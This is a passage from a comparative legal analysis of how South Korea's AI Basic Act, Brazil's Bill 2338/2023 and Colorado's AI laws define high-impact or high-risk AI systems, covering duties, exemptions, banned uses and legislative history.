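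| User protection | Tests the system and builds in an emergency stop | Tests it in real use, takes complaints, and lets users object and seek redress |
| Human oversight | Designs the points at which a person can step in | Keeps the ability to pause or switch off the system |
| Records | Keeps them for five years | Keeps them for five years |

An AI-using operator that has not materially changed the system may adopt the developer's measures on risk, explanation and user protection, but it must arrange its own oversight and keep its own records. An operator that fundamentally changes a system also becomes a developer. The guidance gives the example of a firm that builds a general-purpose model into a high-impact system. If our firm built its scoring program on someone else's chat model, it would have the developer's duties for the program.

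Article 34 leaves the details to a ministry notice, which the ministry may only "recommend" that firms follow. The ministry published a draft in March 2026 but had not issued the final version by 29 October, as reported in 부산일보's *사내용 AI까지 규제?…한경협, AI기본법 19건 손질 건의* (2026). Firms have therefore owed these duties since January without a final official text on how to carry them out.

Article 35 is weaker, requiring a firm only to "endeavor" to assess a high-impact system's effects on people's fundamental rights before offering it. The ministry cannot fine a firm that makes no such effort or order it to make one. The incentive comes from public procurement, where state bodies must give priority to products that have been assessed. A separate article requires a firm to tell users beforehand that a product or service runs on high-impact AI.

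### How the ministry narrowed the list

Many entries in the ministry's guideline make high-impact status depend on how automated a system is, as Park's summary shows, although the text of Article 2(4) does not.

| Area in the Act | What the guideline of January 2026 counts |
|---|---|
| Energy and drinking water | Fully automated supply |
| Health care | Services in which medical staff cannot actively intervene |
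| Medical devices | Devices in the highest of four risk classes |
| Nuclear materials and facilities | Certain facilities |
| Biometrics in policing | Certain uses in investigations or arrests |
| Hiring | Fully automated hiring |
| Loans | Certain reviews that AI significantly affects |
| Transport | Cars at Level 4 or above, self-navigating ships and aircraft, trains, and certain facilities and systems |
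| Public services | Certain fully automated decisions on eligibility, ranking and cost |
| Pupil assessment | Level tests, student records and exams in primary and secondary schools |

The Enforcement Decree, the main set of rules under the Act, exempts digital medical products, nuclear power facilities, self-driving cars and self-navigating ships from some or all of the duties in Article 34 if they comply with the laws of their own sector. This means a nuclear operator, for example, does not have to produce two sets of safety documents for two authorities. The exemptions may leave gaps if a sector's laws do not deal well with AI, and the decree does not settle whether they do.

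At a briefing in January 2026 the ministry went further than the guideline. According to *AI 기본법 시행 앞두고…정부 "규제보다 진흥"* (2026), a report by the broadcaster SBS, officials said that a system can be high-impact only if no human intervenes, and that for now this meant little more than cars at Level 4 and above. At Level 4 a car drives itself under set conditions, with nobody ready to take over. These cars are the ministry's one clear example of high-impact AI, but self-driving cars are also on the decree's list of exemptions. Their makers may therefore owe few or none of the main duties, which are in Article 34, provided that they comply with the law on self-driving cars.

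The officials' statement seems inconsistent with the guideline, which counts certain loan reviews as high-impact even when AI only influences them and does not require full automation for school exams. Eichen also reads the guideline less strictly. He treats human oversight as one factor among several and says that a medical device's risk class determines whether it qualifies. The officials may have meant that few other systems on the Korean market qualified at the time. The guideline is better evidence of the ministry's considered view than a briefing, although a court could disagree with both.

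Hiring shows why the wording matters. Just before the Act took effect, a ministry official told the newspaper 경향신문 that a system which recommends candidates is not high-impact if the personnel department takes the final decision (*22일 세계 첫 'AI 기본법' 전면 시행…'미완의 출발'*). Suppose that 500 people apply for a job, a program ranks them, and a recruiter reads the top 20 applications and hires one person. The recruiter took the final decision, but no person read the other 480 applications. Lee Geun-woo doubts that a human name on the approval form is enough if staff simply copy the program's ranking. He adds that a system with only an "approve" button is evidence that the review was a formality. Eichen agrees that a rubber stamp would not count as a substantive review. The question hardly arises in the EU because of the profiling rule.

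The emphasis on automation also fits the safety uses badly. If a program advises a power grid operator which lines to disconnect during a fault, and the operator has ten seconds to accept the advice, the supply isn't fully automated. The program would therefore seem to fall outside the guideline's entry, yet a wrong recommendation could black out a city. Human review reduces the risk only if the reviewer has the time and knowledge to notice a mistake.

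The ministry's approach is defensible because a person who really reviews each result can catch errors, and a rule based on automation covers more systems as firms automate more decisions, without any change in the law. Park reports that the ministry sees the high-impact rules as aimed at future risks. But the rule may become harder to apply as AI takes on longer tasks. 김 reported the view of Jung Jun-hwa, a researcher at the National Assembly Research Service, on AI agents, which carry out many steps for a user. If a person checks only at the end, the harm may already have happened, but if a person must approve every step, there is little point in using the agent. Jung suggests specifying which actions need approval in advance.

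### The hiring company or the job applicant

Park's main criticism concerns whom the duties protect. In his example, company A develops hiring software, B resells it unchanged, C uses it to recruit staff, and D applies to C for a job.

Under the EU's Act, A is the provider, B is a distributor with light duties, C is the deployer, and D is an affected person. A and C have duties meant to protect D. Under the Korean ministry's guidelines, A is both a developer and an AI-using operator, B is an AI-using operator, and C is a "user", whom A and B must protect. D has no protected role.

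The result follows from two definitions. An AI-using operator "provides" AI products or services, which the ministry takes to mean supplying AI to others. C offers D a chance at a job, not AI, so C is not an operator. A "user" is anyone who receives an AI product or service, and C is a user because it received one from B. By the same reasoning, the protected user is the hospital rather than the patient, and the railway company rather than its passengers.

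Park objects that this protects the party that needs protection least. C already knows that it has bought hiring software, so it gains little from being told that AI is involved, and it can rely on its contract if the software fails. B, which may be a small start-up, must monitor how a much larger customer uses the product. Park compares AI law with environmental law, which protects everyone whom pollution reaches and not only the polluter's customers, and argues that AI also affects people regardless of contracts.

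According to Park, the ministry took this position because it wanted to spare businesses across the economy from deployers' duties without asking the National Assembly to amend the Act. He also suggests that the ministry, which regulates telecommunications, carried over a habit of protecting subscribers from network operators. The first explanation fits the guideline well. The second is a guess about motives, and Park is not a neutral observer. He advised the ministry against copying the EU in 2021, belongs to a division of the presidential council on AI strategy that has criticised the Act, and led the drafting of a prototype for that council's demands.

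His reading of the guidelines still seems largely right. He reports that, under the guideline on determining high-impact AI, firms that offer the results of their own use of AI as a product or service are not AI-using operators. Eichen is less categorical. He counts firms that use off-the-shelf AI to provide a service as AI-using operators, and thinks the duty to give notice seems to apply when the system they use is high-impact. On Eichen's reading, a bank that buys a loan-scoring program might have to tell applicants about it. Whether a bank has this duty seems unsettled even when it builds its own program, the case that Kang Ji-won raised in Seoul in November.

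The Korean rules take some account of job applicants. The guideline on operators' duties recommends that firms consider the people an AI system affects, even if they are not its users, and the impact assessment in Article 35 covers everyone's fundamental rights. But firms only have to make an effort to carry out the assessment, and Park finds no basis in the Act for the recommendation. He thinks a court should read "AI-using operator" to mean companies like C, as the EU's word "deployer" does. Even then, the Act would still refer to protecting users, and a job applicant is not obviously the user of a hiring program, so protecting D would probably require an amendment.

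### Objections from opposite sides

Civil society groups say the Act provides too little protection. The lawyers' association Minbyun, the Institute for Digital Rights, the Digital Justice Network and People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy campaigned for a law closer to the EU's, including bans on some uses. Kim Ha-na, who chairs Minbyun's committee on digital information, told 경향신문 that the Act omits the rights of people affected by AI and should ban systems that work on people's subconscious, as EU law does. The groups agree with Park about affected people, but Park otherwise wants fewer general duties and more rules for each sector.

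The National Human Rights Commission, a state body, has taken a similar position. In 2023 it opposed the principle of allowing first and regulating later, and called for a human rights impact assessment. Article 35 provides for a voluntary one. In September 2025 the Commission objected to proposals to postpone the Act, and in December it asked the ministry to revise the draft decree with more regard for human dignity.

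Businesses complain mostly that the Act is vague. The Federation of Korean Industries, which represents large companies, sent the ministry nineteen requests in October 2026, according to 부산일보. It asked the government to distinguish AI used inside a company from AI offered to outside customers, and to treat affiliates that share a system as one company. It limited this request to systems that are not high-impact, so it did not ask for an exemption for in-house AI that screens staff or borrowers.

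Some of the federation's other requests would probably improve the law for everyone. It proposed that a company which turns ordinary office AI into high-impact AI should be responsible for risk management, as in the EU. At present, developers need only make an effort to give information to the firms that build on their AI, while both must publish their compliance measures on their websites. The federation wanted to replace the publication requirement with a binding duty on developers to give those firms the information. This would help a firm that has to explain a system it did not build, but the public would see less. The federation also asked whether AI that searches for new drugs or predicts toxicity counts as a research tool and so falls outside the high-impact class under the guideline.

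The ministry calls its approach the minimum necessary regulation. In January 2026 Kim Kyung-man, who heads its AI policy office, said he did not think the Act was perfect and that the ministry would work on amendments while applying it. The chairman of the Assembly's legislation committee had taken a similar position in December 2024, when he urged colleagues to pass the bill and fix it later. In September 2026, as calls to slow AI development spread, the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said Korea was in no position to slow down.

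The ministry has partly answered the complaint about vagueness by narrowing the list. "Fully automated" is easier to apply than "significant impact", at least where no human is involved in the result. But the narrower test gives the civil society groups more reason to object, and firms still have to guess what phrases such as "certain loan reviews" cover. 김 reports that some companies are considering their own "medium-risk" class for services that may harm consumers without being high-impact.

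### The grace period and the pending changes

The grace period will last at least a year and has no firm end date. During it, the ministry will not impose fines and will investigate only serious cases, such as those involving loss of life or human rights abuses, according to Park. Eichen notes that the ministry can still order a firm to correct a breach. Lee Geun-woo reminds companies that their duties under the law already apply.

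The July 2026 amendments to the Korean Act did not change the ten areas. They require public bodies to consider AI products first when making purchases, and they support groups that find AI hard to use, according to Edaily. They also created an official check for AI products bought by the public sector. In *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야*, the lawyer Lee Kwang-wook (2026) warns firms not to confuse this check with the ministry's confirmation under Article 33.

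Larger changes are under discussion. Under the presidential council's action plan, finalized in February 2026, the ministry is to make "affected persons" the people the Act protects, divide duties more clearly among developers, distributors and deployers, and exclude general-purpose models from the high-impact class. In March the ministry set up a study group and gave it examples of possible amendments, according to ZDNet Korea's *시행 두 달만 재정비 나선 AI기본법* (2026). They included a definition of "deployer", a state register of high-impact systems, and a narrower definition of high-impact AI that would cover systems "intended to be used" in a listed area rather than those actually used there.

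The two changes to definitions depend on each other. If only the "intended to be used" change were made, the developer of a general chat assistant would have no duties when a company used it to rank job applicants. The company might have none either, because the current guidelines treat it as a user. With a definition of "deployer", the law could make the company responsible. The ministry planned to bring the proposals to the presidential council in the last quarter of 2026.

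Members of the National Assembly have also introduced amendments, nine between 22 June and 3 August alone, according to 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. Jeon Jong-deok of the Progressive Party and ten colleagues would add AI that significantly influences job placement, the allocation of tasks and the management of workers. This would settle whether "such as employment" covers those uses, and would bring the Korean list closer to the fourth area of Annex III. None of the nine had become law when 안 reported on them in August.

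세계일보's *정부, AI 입법 기준 통일…초지능·사이버보안 등 7개 TF 가동* reported that on 6 November the presidential council adopted a framework under which ministries should amend the Basic Act or other existing laws before proposing separate AI laws. Assembly members and ministries had proposed 477 AI-related bills since the current Assembly opened in 2024, compared with 170 in the whole previous term. The list of areas will therefore probably remain central to Korean AI law, even if its content changes.

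The guideline will change sooner than the Act. The ministry is rewriting it with examples of harm that it has collected, and aims to finish in January 2027, or by the middle of that year at the latest, according to 서울신문's *생명·안전 침해 땐 ‘AI 책임’ 부과… “한국, 속도 늦출 여유 없다”* (2026). It has had few cases to learn from. The ministry estimates that the Act as a whole covers about 1,800 Korean companies, but by mid-September firms had submitted only about ten requests for confirmation. No press report up to mid-November appears to name a system that the ministry has confirmed as high-impact. The ministry may have confirmed some without announcing them, or firms may have concluded after the January briefing that they didn't need to ask.

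## Brazil: the high-risk list in Bill 2338/2023

The Korean Act gives no protected role to a job applicant whom a scoring program rejects. If the program were high-risk, Article 6 of Brazil's bill would let her demand an explanation of the score, contest it and ask a human to review it. Article 11 would let her go to court, alone or with others, to enforce those rights. People affected by any other AI system would have only the general rights in Article 5: to know that they are dealing with AI, to privacy and data protection, and to protection from unlawful discrimination.

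Brazil's Senate approved the bill on 10 December 2024, but the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, was still considering it nearly two years later. The bill calls the provider a "developer" and the deployer an "applicator". For a high-risk system, Article 18 would require both to keep records, check the system's accuracy and take steps against discriminatory bias. Article 25 would also require an algorithmic impact assessment, covering the system's effects on fundamental rights and ways to prevent or reverse the harmful ones. Under Article 23, a public body that could not remove or substantially reduce the risks it found would have to stop using the system.

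### The twelve entries in Article 14

Article 14 lists twelve uses. Some come with a condition that a system must meet before it counts as high-risk.

| Item | Use | Condition or exception |
|---|---|---|
| I | Safety devices in running critical infrastructure, such as traffic control and water and electricity networks | Significant risk to people's physical integrity "and" of interrupting essential services, "in an illicit or abusive manner"; the device must also be decisive for the result, the operation or access to the service |
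| II | Selecting students; decisive assessments of their progress; monitoring them | In selection, AI must be a determining factor; monitoring purely for security is exempt |
| III | Recruiting, screening and evaluating candidates; promotion and dismissal; assessing workers' performance and behaviour | None |
| IV | Granting, reviewing, reducing or withdrawing essential public and private services, including welfare and social security | None |
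| V | Sorting calls and setting priorities for essential public services, such as firefighting and medical care | None |
| VI | Helping judicial authorities to investigate facts and apply the law | Risk to individual freedoms and the democratic rule of law; administrative work is exempt |
| VII | Autonomous vehicles in public spaces | Their use may create a significant risk to people's physical integrity |
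| VIII | Assisting medical diagnoses and procedures | Significant risk to people's physical and mental integrity |
| IX | Police analysis of large data sets to find patterns and behavioural profiles | None |
| X | Assessing the credibility of evidence; predicting offences by profiling people | None |
| XI | Recognising emotions from biometric data | Systems that only confirm a person's identity are exempt |
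| XII | Assessing whether people may enter the country | None |

Half of the entries have no condition. Only the entries on infrastructure, vehicles and medicine, where a failure could kill people, require a significant risk of physical harm. The developer of a hiring program only has to check whether it falls under item III, while the developer of a power grid control system has to check item I and then judge how dangerous the system is. Senators may have wanted to spare harmless software in large technical fields, but the condition makes it hardest to predict which systems are on the list in the areas where accidents would be worst.

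Item I is the hardest to apply. If a fault made a program at a waterworks add too much chlorine, people could fall ill while the water kept running. The Portuguese wording, given in an amendment published by the Senado Federal, the upper house, joins the risks to people's safety and to the supply with "e", meaning "and". On a strict reading, the program would not be high-risk because it would have to threaten both. *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* (Zanatta and Rielli, 2024) translates the passage with "or", which would cover the program. The phrase "in an illicit or abusive manner" is also hard to apply here, since a software fault is normally an accident. Regulators would probably read the entry broadly, because Article 14 opens by referring to the probability and severity of harm, but a company's lawyers would have good grounds to argue otherwise.

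The EU covers most medical software through product law, whereas item VIII lists diagnosis directly. A program that looks for tumours on scans would usually meet the condition, since a missed tumour can kill the patient. Its developer could still argue that the risk is small because a doctor makes the final diagnosis, and it is unclear from the text how much weight that argument deserves.

Item IV covers public benefits regardless of how serious the effect is. A program that helps a welfare office decide which families lose a payment would be high-risk even if the payment were small.

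A single exemption applies to the whole list. A system is not high-risk if it is an "intermediate technology" that does not influence or determine the result, or if it performs a restricted procedural task. The EU has similar exemptions but never grants them to systems that profile people, and Article 14 has no such rule. A program that ranks job applicants would still be high-risk, because a ranking influences the result. A university could more easily avoid the high-risk class under item II. It could rank applicants with such a program, interview the best of them, and argue that the ranking was not the determining factor.

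### Credit scoring

Credit scoring is not on the Brazilian list, though an earlier version included it. In its briefing *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA* (2025), Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of more than fifty civil society organisations, asked the Chamber to put it back. The coalition argued that studies had found a high risk of unfair discrimination in these systems, and that people who are wrongly refused credit lose access to other rights that depend on it.

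A lawyer could argue that item IV still covers bank loans, as an essential private service. The argument looks weak, because the drafters once had a separate entry for credit and dropped it. According to Zanatta and Rielli, when the Senate's rapporteur, Eduardo Gomes, presented his report in December 2024, he emphasised that the banks' federation, Febraban, supported it. He also cited the support of a digital rights coalition, so Febraban's support is poor evidence that the banks got the entry removed.

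Article 20 of Brazil's General Data Protection Law of 2018 already lets people ask for a review of fully automated decisions about their credit. But the bill's duties for high-risk systems, including the impact assessment, would apply to the bank's program only if a regulator added credit scoring to the list.

### Classification without an obligation to classify

Article 12 lets a company carry out a preliminary assessment of its own system's risk level before putting the system on the market or into use. The assessment is optional, unlike the status check that Korean firms must make. A company that does one can get priority treatment when it later seeks a certificate of conformity, and it can use the result to help show that it complies with the law.

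A hiring program would still be legally high-risk if its developer skipped the voluntary assessment, and the developer would still owe the same duties. Sectoral regulators could ask for the assessment, and the authority that coordinates them could reclassify a system after hearing the company. But regulators would first have to know that the system existed, and a voluntary assessment produces no records from the companies most likely to misclassify their systems.

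The coalition wants to replace "may" with a duty, and to simplify or waive assessments for small firms and start-ups. It argues that this would not slow innovation, since Article 1 excludes research, development and testing before a system reaches the market, though tests in real conditions must follow the law. This argument addresses concerns about research better than concerns about paperwork, but a simplified self-assessment is a modest burden. A company that thinks its system falls outside the high-risk class can also petition the regulator under Article 16, much as Korean firms can ask their ministry for confirmation.

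### Excessive risk

Article 13 bans a separate category, which the bill calls "excessive risk". Nobody may develop, implement or use AI systems:

- for the purpose of inducing people to behave in ways that harm their own or others' health, safety or fundamental rights
- for the purpose of exploiting people's vulnerabilities, with the aim or effect of inducing such behaviour
- for the purpose of judging people's traits or past behaviour to assess the risk that they will commit crimes
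- for the purpose of enabling or facilitating the creation of child sexual abuse material
- for universal scoring of people by public authorities, where this is illegitimate or disproportionate
- in autonomous weapons
- for identifying people remotely by their biometric data, in real time and in public spaces, with four exceptions

Article 13 bans autonomous weapons, which Article 4 defines as systems that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Article 1 exempts systems developed and used "solely and exclusively" for national defence from the whole law, so the ban would not apply to an autonomous drone that the army commissioned for its own use. It would apply if a company sold the same drone to the army and to police forces, because the drone would no longer be solely for defence. The ban therefore mainly covers police, private security and criminals.

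The ban on predicting crime seems to conflict with the high-risk list. Article 13 prohibits using personality traits or past behaviour to assess the risk that a person will offend, but item X of Article 14 lists the prediction of offences through profiling as high-risk, which makes it legal under strict duties. Item X may cover only predictions made during an existing investigation, but its wording includes potential offences. The coalition would resolve the conflict by banning this kind of prediction. It also wants to ban most emotion recognition, which item XI permits, because research has not shown that faces reliably reveal what people feel.

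Its broadest criticism concerns the words "for the purpose of". An image generator that can produce child abuse material would escape the ban as long as nobody built it for that purpose, and a developer's purpose is hard to prove. Article 13 partly addresses this by also requiring developers to take measures against the use of their systems for any banned purpose. The image generator would stay legal, but a developer with no safeguards would be in breach.

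Companion chatbots raise the same difficulty. Zanatta and Rielli think the bill would prohibit chatbots that play characters and encourage harmful behaviour, and they mention a 14-year-old in the United States who died after using one compulsively. The chatbots' makers would reply that the purpose is conversation. A court could apply the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities even if inducing harm was only an "effect" and not the aim, but it would still have to find that exploitation was the purpose.

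The exceptions allow the police to use face recognition in certain criminal investigations with a judge's permission, in searches for victims and missing people or where there is a grave and imminent threat to life, to catch someone in the act of a crime punishable by more than two years in prison, and to recapture fugitives or carry out warrants. The coalition, which wants a complete ban on its use for public security, objects that these exceptions legalise much of what the police already do. It points to errors that fall most heavily on Black Brazilians and have led to the detention of innocent people. It also notes that the exceptions do not place the permitted uses in the high-risk class, and that no entry in Article 14 clearly does so. Article 23 partly addresses this by requiring an impact assessment before public authorities use biometric systems to identify people.

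### Who could change the high-risk list

The bill would let a network of regulators, the National System for Artificial Intelligence Regulation and Governance (SIA), revise the list. In the version that Zanatta and Rielli describe, which a Senate committee approved on 5 December 2024, Brazil's data protection authority coordinates the network. The other members include the Central Bank, the regulators for telecommunications, health products, civil aviation and electricity, a cooperation council and a committee of experts. The data protection authority would also write rules for activities that have no regulator of their own.

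Under Article 15 the SIA may identify new high-risk uses, taking into account the probability and severity of harm and at least one of ten criteria. Several concern how large or lasting a harm could be:

- how far the damage can be reversed
- the extent and probability of the risks, after considering precautions and expected benefits
- a high potential for systemic damage, such as to cybersecurity
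- a high potential for material or moral damage, or for unlawful discrimination
- significant risks to health, for individuals or collectively

The rest deal with access to essential services, effects on vulnerable groups, effects on children, a record of past harm, and systems too opaque to supervise properly.

Size and irreversibility therefore both count, but neither is required. The SIA could list a use because it significantly affected a vulnerable group, even if each person's loss were small and easy to correct. It could also list a use that threatened enormous and permanent harm to people who were not vulnerable. The article does not set a minimum number of victims or rank the criteria. The European Commission would have to prove more to list a use, because it must weigh all eleven of its criteria.

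The SIA also seems able to add to the twelve existing entries, whereas the Commission cannot go beyond its eight areas. Article 15 provides for new high-risk uses without confining them to Article 14. Article 16 is narrower and requires the sectoral regulators to draw up lists "within the purposes and contexts" of Article 14. The most natural reading is that each regulator fills in the details of the existing entries and the SIA as a whole may add others. On that reading, the SIA could list companion chatbots because of their effect on children.

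Regulators could also narrow the high-risk class by listing uses that fall outside it. For example, the health regulator could decide that item VIII does not cover software that measures bones on X-rays. Articles 15 and 16 do not let a regulator delete an entry outright, which would presumably take an act of Congress. Before changing the classification, the authorities would have to consult the public, analyse the regulatory impact and hear the industries affected. They would also have to provide a transition period for newly listed uses.

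The coalition says that uses can be added to the banned list, too, but not removed from it. But Articles 15 and 16 mention only high-risk uses, so it is doubtful that a regulator could use them to ban anything.

### What the Senate removed

The Senate already had a bill from the Chamber, Bill 21/2020. Gomes summarised it in his June 2024 report as ten articles of foundations, principles and guidelines for AI. Much of Brazilian business wanted a law of that kind, with no risk classes, in 2021 and 2022. Data Privacy Brasil, the research organisation Zanatta and Rielli belong to, argued in Senate hearings that a federal law without specific rules for excessive and high risks would be ineffective.

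A committee of jurists led by Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, and the law professor Laura Schertel Mendes spent a year preparing an alternative. The Senate's president introduced it as a bill, *Projeto de Lei N° 2338, de 2023* (Pacheco, 2023). Data Privacy Brasil helped draft the bill and campaigned for it, so its account of the negotiations comes from a participant. In that account, Zanatta and Rielli report that the jurists' basic structure, which grades risks and sets heavier duties for higher ones, remained to the end. The details changed in several rounds under Gomes, who led a committee the Senate had created in August 2023.

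In 2024, senators dropped the plan for one central AI authority to enforce the bill and chose a network of existing regulators instead, partly because businesses did not want a new state agency to hold so much power. The bodies that already supervise banks, airlines and hospital equipment would therefore decide how the high-risk list applies in those sectors.

Zanatta and Rielli write that on 28 November 2024, Gomes removed workers' right to take part in impact assessments and rules on mass layoffs, at the request of the National Confederation of Industry (CNI). The confederation, Google and Meta had resisted the bill, according to the news site Brasil de Fato. Senator Marcos Rogério wanted to delete the remaining worker protections, arguing that they "create excessive bureaucracy" and could hinder the adoption of AI, but Gomes refused. Under the final text, the authorities are to write guidelines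 with the labour ministry on limiting job losses, improving workplace safety, supporting collective agreements and training staff.

The employment entry stayed in the high-risk list despite these changes. If a company used AI to choose which 200 employees to dismiss, item III would make the system high-risk, and each of those employees could ask for an explanation and a human review. But the unions lost the rules that covered the dismissals collectively, and staff lost any right to see the assessment while it was being written.

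Social media algorithms were the other major category removed from the list. An earlier version included large-scale automated systems that recommend and distribute content to maximise time spent online, where these could seriously endanger freedom of expression, access to information or other fundamental rights. That entry was gone by the time the committee voted on 5 December. Gomes also removed risks to the integrity of information, freedom of expression, the democratic process and political pluralism from the criteria for adding new uses. A new Article 77 reserved the regulation of online content, including the use of AI to moderate or recommend it, for a separate law, so the SIA could not restore the entry by itself.

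Gomes justified the change by the need to guarantee freedom of expression in a democratic society. It was also a concession made as part of a deal. Brasil de Fato reported that the government and opposition disagreed over passages requiring AI to respect the integrity of information, and that their agreement let the committee approve the bill without a recorded vote. The coalition answers that recommendation systems can discriminate and shape people's behaviour, especially that of children and the elderly, and that listing them as high-risk would not amount to regulating platforms.

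Gomes's reason seems to be a stronger argument against the criteria than against the entry for recommendation systems. A regulator that could act on anything that threatened "pluralism" might have affected a lot of lawful speech. Classifying a recommendation system as high-risk would mostly have required companies to test it, keep records and carry out an impact assessment, though they could reasonably have worried about what changes a regulator would ask for after reading the assessment.

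Zanatta and Rielli also describe pressure, possibly with the federal government's support, to weaken the opening words of Article 15, which would have weakened the power to add new uses. The attempt failed. Brasil de Fato reported that the full Senate approved the bill five days after the committee's vote.

### Two years in the Chamber

The Chamber received the bill on 17 March 2025 and formed a special committee (members listed in Câmara dos Deputados, 2025). Aguinaldo Ribeiro of the Progressistas party became rapporteur on 20 May and was responsible for drafting the committee's opinion and any changes to the text. The committee held twelve public hearings between 20 May and 30 September (Data Privacy Brasil, 2025).

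In late May 2026, Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026) expected the bill to return to the Chamber's agenda, together with a government bill that would create the SIA, and warned that the text, if unchanged, could create uncertainty instead of the predictability it promised. On 9 June the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote until he had an agreement with the Senate, according to Lins (2026), in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*. Ribeiro's report was still unfinished, as Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* (2026) also noted. By mid-July Congress had postponed the matter until after the October elections, as reported in Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026).

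Motta had a practical reason to want the Senate's agreement in advance. Under Brazil's constitution, a bill that began in the Senate must return there if the Chamber changes it, as The Rio Times explains. If Ribeiro restored credit scoring to the list, for example, the senators would have to vote on the bill again.

President Lula won the runoff on 25 October with 51.79 per cent of the valid votes (Xinhua, *Lula declares victory in Brazil's presidential runoff; Flavio Bolsonaro refuses to concede*, 2026). His opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro, asked for the election to be annulled (PBS News, *Incumbent Lula is declared winner of Brazil's election as Bolsonaro rejects results*, 2026). In his victory speech, Lula called for stronger digital regulation and promised to work with the newly elected conservative Congress. Disagreement over such regulation had already led to the removal of social media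 algorithms from the bill, so the election result does not obviously favour a longer high-risk list.

On 5 November the Chamber's record showed no opinion from Ribeiro and no date for a vote, so the Chamber had no list to compare with the Senate's. About forty related bills were attached to the main one. Ribeiro told a conference on 11 November that ordinary legislation cannot keep pace with the technology and that the rules should have flexible mechanisms for frequent updating (Correio Braziliense, *Regulação da IA é principal desafio, afirma Aguinaldo Ribeiro*, 2026). He also mentioned AI executives' fear of losing control of their systems. His remarks are consistent with keeping or widening Article 15, but he did not commit to any list.

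After the election, the Chamber did approve new competition rules for digital markets, by 311 votes to 160 on 3 December, as reported in *Câmara aprova projeto para regular concorrência em mercados digitais* (2026). That bill selects platforms by size, covering only those with revenue of at least 50 billion reais worldwide and 5 billion in Brazil that also meet other criteria. Opposition deputies complained that it would let the competition authority keep inventing new obligations. They could make the same complaint about letting regulators add uses to the high-risk list.

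If the Chamber passed the AI bill without changes, under Article 80 most of it would start to apply 730 days after publication. Even if the law were published on 1 January 2027, the high-risk duties would not start until about the beginning of 2029, a little over a year after the postponed EU duties for Annex III begin.

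## Colorado: consequential decisions, from the 2024 Act to its replacement

Colorado's list has included lending from the start, while Brazil's senators dropped credit scoring from theirs. The state passed its first AI law in May 2024, seven months before the Brazilian Senate voted, and replaced it two years later, before any company had to comply with it. Both versions treat a system as serious when it helps decide whether a person gets something such as a job, a loan or a home.

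### The 2024 definition

Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), a high-risk AI system was one that "makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a consequential decision". A consequential decision was one with a material legal or similarly significant effect on whether a consumer received any of the following, or on its cost or terms:

- education enrolment or an education opportunity
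- employment or an employment opportunity
- a financial or lending service
- an essential government service
- health-care services
- housing
- insurance
- a legal service

An AI system's output was a "substantial factor" if it assisted in making the decision and was capable of altering the outcome. This test was easy to meet. A credit score that a loan officer consulted could qualify even if she would have refused the loan anyway, because in principle the score could have changed her mind. The bill exempted narrow procedural tasks and detecting patterns in past decisions, much as Article 6(3) of the EU's AI Act does.

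Every item on Colorado's list is something an institution can refuse a person. The other three lists include such items too, but they also cover technical fields such as energy, water and transport, which Colorado leaves out. A water utility might use one program to choose which households to cut off for unpaid bills and another to control how much chlorine goes into the supply. The first could have been high-risk under the Act, if a court accepted that water supply is an essential government service. A fault in the second could poison a city, but the Act would not have covered it because it makes no decisions about individual consumers.

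The legislators drew up the list this way because they were concerned with algorithmic discrimination, which the bill defined as the use of an AI system that results in unlawful differential treatment or impact disfavouring people because of characteristics such as race, age or disability. A chlorine overdose isn't discrimination because it harms everyone on the same pipe.

Developers and deployers had to use reasonable care to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of this discrimination. A deployer also had to run a risk management programme, assess each system's impact at least once a year, and tell the Attorney General if it discovered that a system had discriminated. Plural Policy's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a summary of the bill, notes that following specified provisions gave a developer a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care.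 Compliance would therefore have protected a company fairly well, unless the Attorney General could show that it had still been careless.

### Why Colorado started again

A press release from Manny Rutinel, who sponsored the bill in the state House, called it "the most far-reaching AI legislation in the country" (Manny for Colorado's *Colorado Passes First-in-the-Nation Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Law* (2024)). But many in the technology industry feared that its requirements would lead companies to avoid doing business in Colorado, according to the law firm Taft's account of the Act's replacement, *Colorado Act Legislation*.

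Governor Jared Polis shared some of these doubts when he signed the bill on 17 May 2024. In a letter to the legislature, he urged it to "significantly improve" the law before it took effect (Workforce Bulletin, 2024). Legislators could not agree on how to do that in time. In a special session in August 2025, they moved the starting date from 1 February to 30 June 2026, according to Werner's *Colorado Governor Signs Landmark AI Consumer Protection Bill into Law* (2024, since updated).

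The federal government then joined the opposition. According to a client note by the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), President Trump's executive order of December 2025 on a national AI policy singled out the Colorado law as "excessive State regulation" and told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with federal deregulation. In April 2026 xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued in the federal district court in Denver, arguing that the Act was unconstitutional, and the US Department of Justice intervened on its side. Polis signed the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 14 May.

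It is hard to say how much the federal pressure mattered. The governor's letter and the first postponement came before the executive order, and Taft describes the new law as the result of several years of negotiation between consumer advocates and business. Legislators also faced their own deadline of 30 June. They would probably have weakened the Act even without the lawsuit, but a suit backed by the Justice Department must have made it less attractive to let the original take effect and amend it later. Senator Robert Rodriguez, a prime sponsor of the 2024 Act, also sponsored its replacement, and Rutinel's name is on the replacement too, so the change was not simply a victory for the original law's opponents.

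### The two definitions compared

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) changes almost every part of the older definition. It drops the term "high-risk" and covers automated decision-making technology (ADMT) used to "materially influence" a consequential decision.

| Part of the definition | 2024 Act | 2026 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | An AI system | Technology that processes personal data and computes an output used to make, guide or assist a decision about an individual |
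| Link to the decision | The output makes the decision, or assists in it and could alter the outcome | The output is a more than trivial factor and affects the outcome |
| Kind of effect | Material legal or similarly significant effect on provision, denial, cost or terms | Any decision relating to provision, access, eligibility, selection or compensation; different prices or terms only if they are likely to limit, delay or fundamentally alter access |
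| Employment | Employment or an employment opportunity | Only where there is or may be an employer-employee relationship |
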